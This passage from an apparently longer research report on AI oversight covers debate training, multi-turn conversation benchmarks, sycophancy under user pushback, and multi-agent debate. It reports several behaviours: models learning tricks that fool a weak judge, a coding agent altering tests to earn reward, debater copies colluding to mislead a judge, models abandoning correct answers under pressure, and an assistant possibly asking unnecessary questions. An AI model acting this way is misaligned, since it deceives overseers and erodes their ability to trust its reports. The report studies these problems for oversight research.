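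Balancing the debate is likely to be harder when the correct answers aren't known. A developer can easily see that a critic is winning almost every debate, but not whether the solutions are actually wrong. The DeepMind team could confirm that its word limits worked because it could measure the proposer's accuracy. For tasks without known answers, a developer might have to choose the rules using checkable problems and hope that they also work there.

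A model's ability to win a judge's approval may also carry over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their problems, the model's mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to win approval was less affected. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while different problems require different mathematics. If so, training on even a few tasks with an exploitable judge could teach a model tricks that it then uses on other tasks.

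To study tasks whose answers can't be checked, the researchers propose training small models with a weak judge, then having a much stronger model that played no part in the training assess the results. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weak judge. It would miss errors that the judge and the stronger model share, and they are likely to share some if they learned from similar data.

Kenton and colleagues expect current AI models to provide the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. They hope more accurate rewards will keep a model from learning to cheat in training and then behaving badly more generally. For example, a programming agent that earns rewards by altering the tests for its code might start to ignore what users want in other situations. The mathematics experiments did not measure whether debate prevents bad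 behavior from spreading in this way.

Debate exposes errors only if both players try to win, but two copies of a model that already shared a hidden aim could agree to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to begin debate training while models are still unlikely to collude, so that the rewards discourage collusion from the start.

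## How models behave in long conversations

A supervisor can rely on dialogue only if the AI system behaves well over several turns. It should ask when a request is unclear, accept valid corrections, resist wrong ones, and finish with a better answer than it started with. Researchers have tested ordinary assistants on all four behaviors. In most tests, another model or a fixed script plays the user, and there is much less evidence from conversations with real people.

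### One task spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models do as well when a user reveals a task bit by bit as when the user states it all at once. One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours and then have to give up that answer.

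The researchers split 600 instructions like this. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. Fifteen models worked on each task ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. For comparison, the same models also received single messages containing either the original instruction or a list of all the pieces. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

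| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, spreading a task over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Presenting the same pieces in a single list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The scoring even favoured the multi-turn version, because a model could answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

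Models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then built on their own wrong attempts. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A model could have avoided the problem by waiting or asking questions, since the simulated user answered a question with the relevant information.

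### Lost ability or lost consistency

Laban and colleagues also examined how much the ten attempts at each task differed. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71 when the model received the task in pieces, while the 10th fell from 68 to 24. Averaged over all the models, ability fell by 16% and inconsistency rose by 112%. They conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able.

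That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. A model that solves a problem ten times out of ten scores 100 at both the 10th and 90th percentiles. If it then solves the problem only six times out of ten, the 90th percentile is still 100 but the 10th is 0, so the whole loss counts as inconsistency. Measured ability falls only when the model almost never succeeds. Still, the result shows that a model that fails in one conversation can often succeed in another, which is a good reason to start a new one.

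Reminders within the same conversation helped less. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original instruction, 59% with one piece of it per turn, and 65% when each message repeated all the earlier ones. A final message that restated everything raised the score to 77%, but Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) say in the conference version of the paper that this message also told the model its earlier solutions were wrong. Warning the model at the start that the user might leave things out added only about 1%. They advise users to collect all the requirements in one message and open a new conversation.

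In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root cause of the performance drop in multi-turn conversations is that the model misreads the user's intent, rather than that it is unreliable. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch reduces the drop significantly. The two explanations may describe the same behavior, since a model that guesses unstated requirements differently each time will also give inconsistent answers.

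### Retests on newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the experiment with newer models. The average drop was 33%, down from 39%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues ran the split tasks on five models. The loss was 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. These losses are much smaller than the original ones partly because the test was different, since GPT-4o itself had lost about 28 points in the 2025 experiment. On the new test, GPT-4o's loss was still less than one and a half times GPT-5.6 Luna's. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole task at once, but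 it lost more than Luna when the task came in pieces.

Giving models a search tool does not remove the problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require several facts, such as when the voice actor of a certain character was born, and split each one across messages in 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. Without a search tool, answer quality fell by 17%. With one, it fell by 11.7% if the tool searched for everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% if it searched only for the latest message. Differences between repeated runs grew by 47%.

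Long conversations produced two kinds of failure. Sometimes the conversational wording led the search tool to the wrong documents. Other times the tool found the right evidence over several turns, but the model failed to put it together. The second failure is more serious for oversight because debates and long interrogations also present evidence in pieces.

Other tests make successive requests in a conversation instead of splitting one task. In *ToolTurns* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. For most models, scores dropped most at the first follow-up and then stayed roughly level. The AI judge did not see the evidence the models gathered for earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that reused this evidence correctly.

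*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on questions written by real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The scores may have fallen only because follow-up questions are harder than opening ones. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses this by comparing each model with its own single-turn answers, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse over several turns.

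### The effect of a model's own earlier replies

A model reads its previous replies along with the user's messages, so an early mistake can influence everything that follows. To measure this, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages the same and had the model write its final answer again.

Average scores rose from 55.0 to 57.7. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. The effect varied a lot between tasks. Scores for commands to other software rose by 22 points, while scores for programming fell by 13, presumably because the erased replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 15 points.

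The researchers then selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, replacing one of the replies improved the result. This figure is partly due to luck, since a conversation with six replies has six chances to improve by chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Luck does not explain all of the improvement, however, because in a smaller check on Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply did better on average than keeping it and regenerating the rest of the conversation.

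When a model's tenth message repeats a claim from its second, the model may be relying on its own earlier text, so a supervisor cannot treat its later answers as independent evidence. The people who questioned Anthropic's assistant in 2022 had a sensible habit of restarting the conversation to get a second opinion.

### When a user objects

Models can also be sycophantic, meaning they agree with what a user says or seems to want even if it is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. It also describes a 2025 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models are too confident in their first answer but overreact to contradiction, so they can seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next.

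How often models change their answers when challenged depends heavily on the model and the wording of the objection. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" When a scripted user asserted something false, they changed 15% to 34% of their answers, and 13% to 27.5% of initially right judgements became wrong.

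*TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) gave several current models correct solutions to problems about forces in a structure, each with a message from a student insisting that the solution was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0% and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%. Not every failure was sycophancy, since Luna could solve only 64.5% of the problems itself. A model that approved every solution would score 100% on this test, so a high score shows good judgement only if the model also rejects wrong solutions.

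Objections help oversight only if they lead a model to drop wrong answers more often than right ones. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), objections without content make models abandon some right answers without getting them to correct wrong ones. The paper also cites earlier work showing that models rarely improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback.

A model that abandons wrong answers more often than right ones can still mislead a supervisor. Suppose it abandons 50% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If it gives 100 answers and 80 are right, it will abandon 10 wrong answers and 16 right ones. A supervisor who assumed every abandoned answer was wrong would be mistaken in 16 of 26 cases.

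Objections influence models more when they include specific content, whether or not that content is true. *Not One Belief* reports that for short factual questions, almost all of the effect comes from the alternative answer the user names, and little from the disagreement itself. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a probability problem. Two lowered performance by 11% and 7%. The third, which supplied a real mistaken solution from a strong model, lowered it by 34%. Some of the best models at solving the problems, including DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most vulnerable. An AI judge in a debate faces this third kind of pressure, since the debater with the wrong answer makes the most plausible case it can.

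### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four small models kept right answers under pressure and corrected wrong ones when given evidence. If a model's first answer was right, a scripted user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

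| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers fixed, evidence as a reference | Wrong answers fixed, evidence as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers without good reason more often than they corrected wrong answers when given good reason. All four models were less influenced by the same evidence when it was presented as the user's opinion. This is a problem for human supervisors, who usually give corrections in that form.

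Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of responses in which the preferred one kept a right answer under pressure. On a fact-checking test, this reduced yielding in Llama-3.1 by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model fixed by about 50 points. Training on examples of accepting good evidence often made models yield more. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one tends to change the other.

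The trade-off between holding firm and accepting corrections is common but not inevitable. Training Llama-3.1 on examples of both behaviours reduced yielding on questions about little-known people and works by 47 points and raised the share of wrong answers it fixed by 14 to 20 points. For every model, however, joint training failed to improve both behaviours on at least one of the four tests. A developer who measures only how often a model holds firm could therefore judge it reliable when it also rejects valid corrections.

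### Discussion among copies of a model

If users can't be relied on to correct a model, other models might do so through multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023.

Much of the benefit comes from having several answers to count. Suppose five models are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, on questions with two options. The majority is right if at least three are right, which has probability

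10(0.6³ × 0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The vote gains eight points before anyone has discussed anything.

Shared errors can remove this gain. Suppose the five models are each right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where they share a common misconception. Each is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right 99% of the time on the first half but only 16% on the second, or 58% overall, slightly worse than a single model. Copies of one model are especially likely to share misconceptions.

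In 2025 experiments by Choi and colleagues, voting beat discussion on average. A vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B was about five percentage points more accurate than a single copy. For Llama3.1-8B, the gain was about ten points.

Voting's lead over discussion depends heavily on one test, simple arithmetic. On that test, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, while discussion lowered accuracy to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. With arithmetic excluded, Qwen's vote and its best discussion are both about 73% accurate, while Llama's vote still leads its best discussion by about two points. Discussion therefore isn't always less accurate than voting, but it seldom justifies the extra computation.

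*Learning from Self-Debate* offers an explanation for why long discussions help less. Even if the models are good at recognising sound arguments, each round adds less than the one before. The models also read more and more of the same text, so their answers become more alike and voting loses its value. Accuracy can therefore rise in the first rounds and fall later.

The paper's remedy is to train a single model on its own disagreements. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the training program picks two of them. In one version, it picks solutions that reach the two most common answers. The model then reads both and writes a new solution. It earns a reward for right answers in both stages, so it cannot succeed simply by agreeing with whatever it reads. The two solutions appear in random order because the more common answer is more often right, and the model could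 otherwise learn to favour the place where that answer usually appears.

This training improved the model's discussions and its solo answers. However, it requires problems with known answers, and the models did not have to handle a participant that tried to mislead them.

A model's confidence may also be less informative when it checks another model's work. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one model construct an answer and another audit it, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. When a sound piece of reasoning was compared with a seriously flawed one, the flawed one had the lower confidence about 80% of the time for the constructor but 63% for the auditor. Chance would be 50%. These results come from one kind of task, scoring work against a list of criteria. If they hold more widely, a supervisor should be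 cautious about trusting a critic because it seems sure.

### How often real users and assistants correct each other

The largest body of evidence from real use is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

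| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
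| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude Code's stops was to ask a clarifying question in the narrow sense, though offering a choice between approaches can serve the same purpose. The data don't measure whether the answers improved the result. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Developers can adjust how often a model asks. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues trained an assistant to ask more or fewer questions depending on a stated penalty for asking.

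New users let the tool act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Another possibility is that people who like to work this way are more likely to keep using the tool.

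If a third of the interruptions by experienced users were corrections or missing context, these users corrected the tool partway through about 3% of turns. The true correction rate must be higher, because people can also point out a mistake in their next message. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations directly. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and mostly concern programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works.

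Laban and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of public chatbot logs by Herlihy and colleagues, which found that users often leave out necessary details and that minor and severe omissions are equally common. The split tasks imitate these omissions, but the simulated user supplies the next piece of the task whether or not the model has just made a wrong assumption. A real user may notice the assumption and object, as Claude Code's users do, so real conversations may go better than the simulations.

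Laban and colleagues expect the opposite, because real users can misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or never supply all the information. The British medical trial, where people often left out symptoms and did much worse than simulated patients, gives some support for this. Their expectation may hold more for patients who cannot judge a diagnosis than for programmers who can test what they receive.
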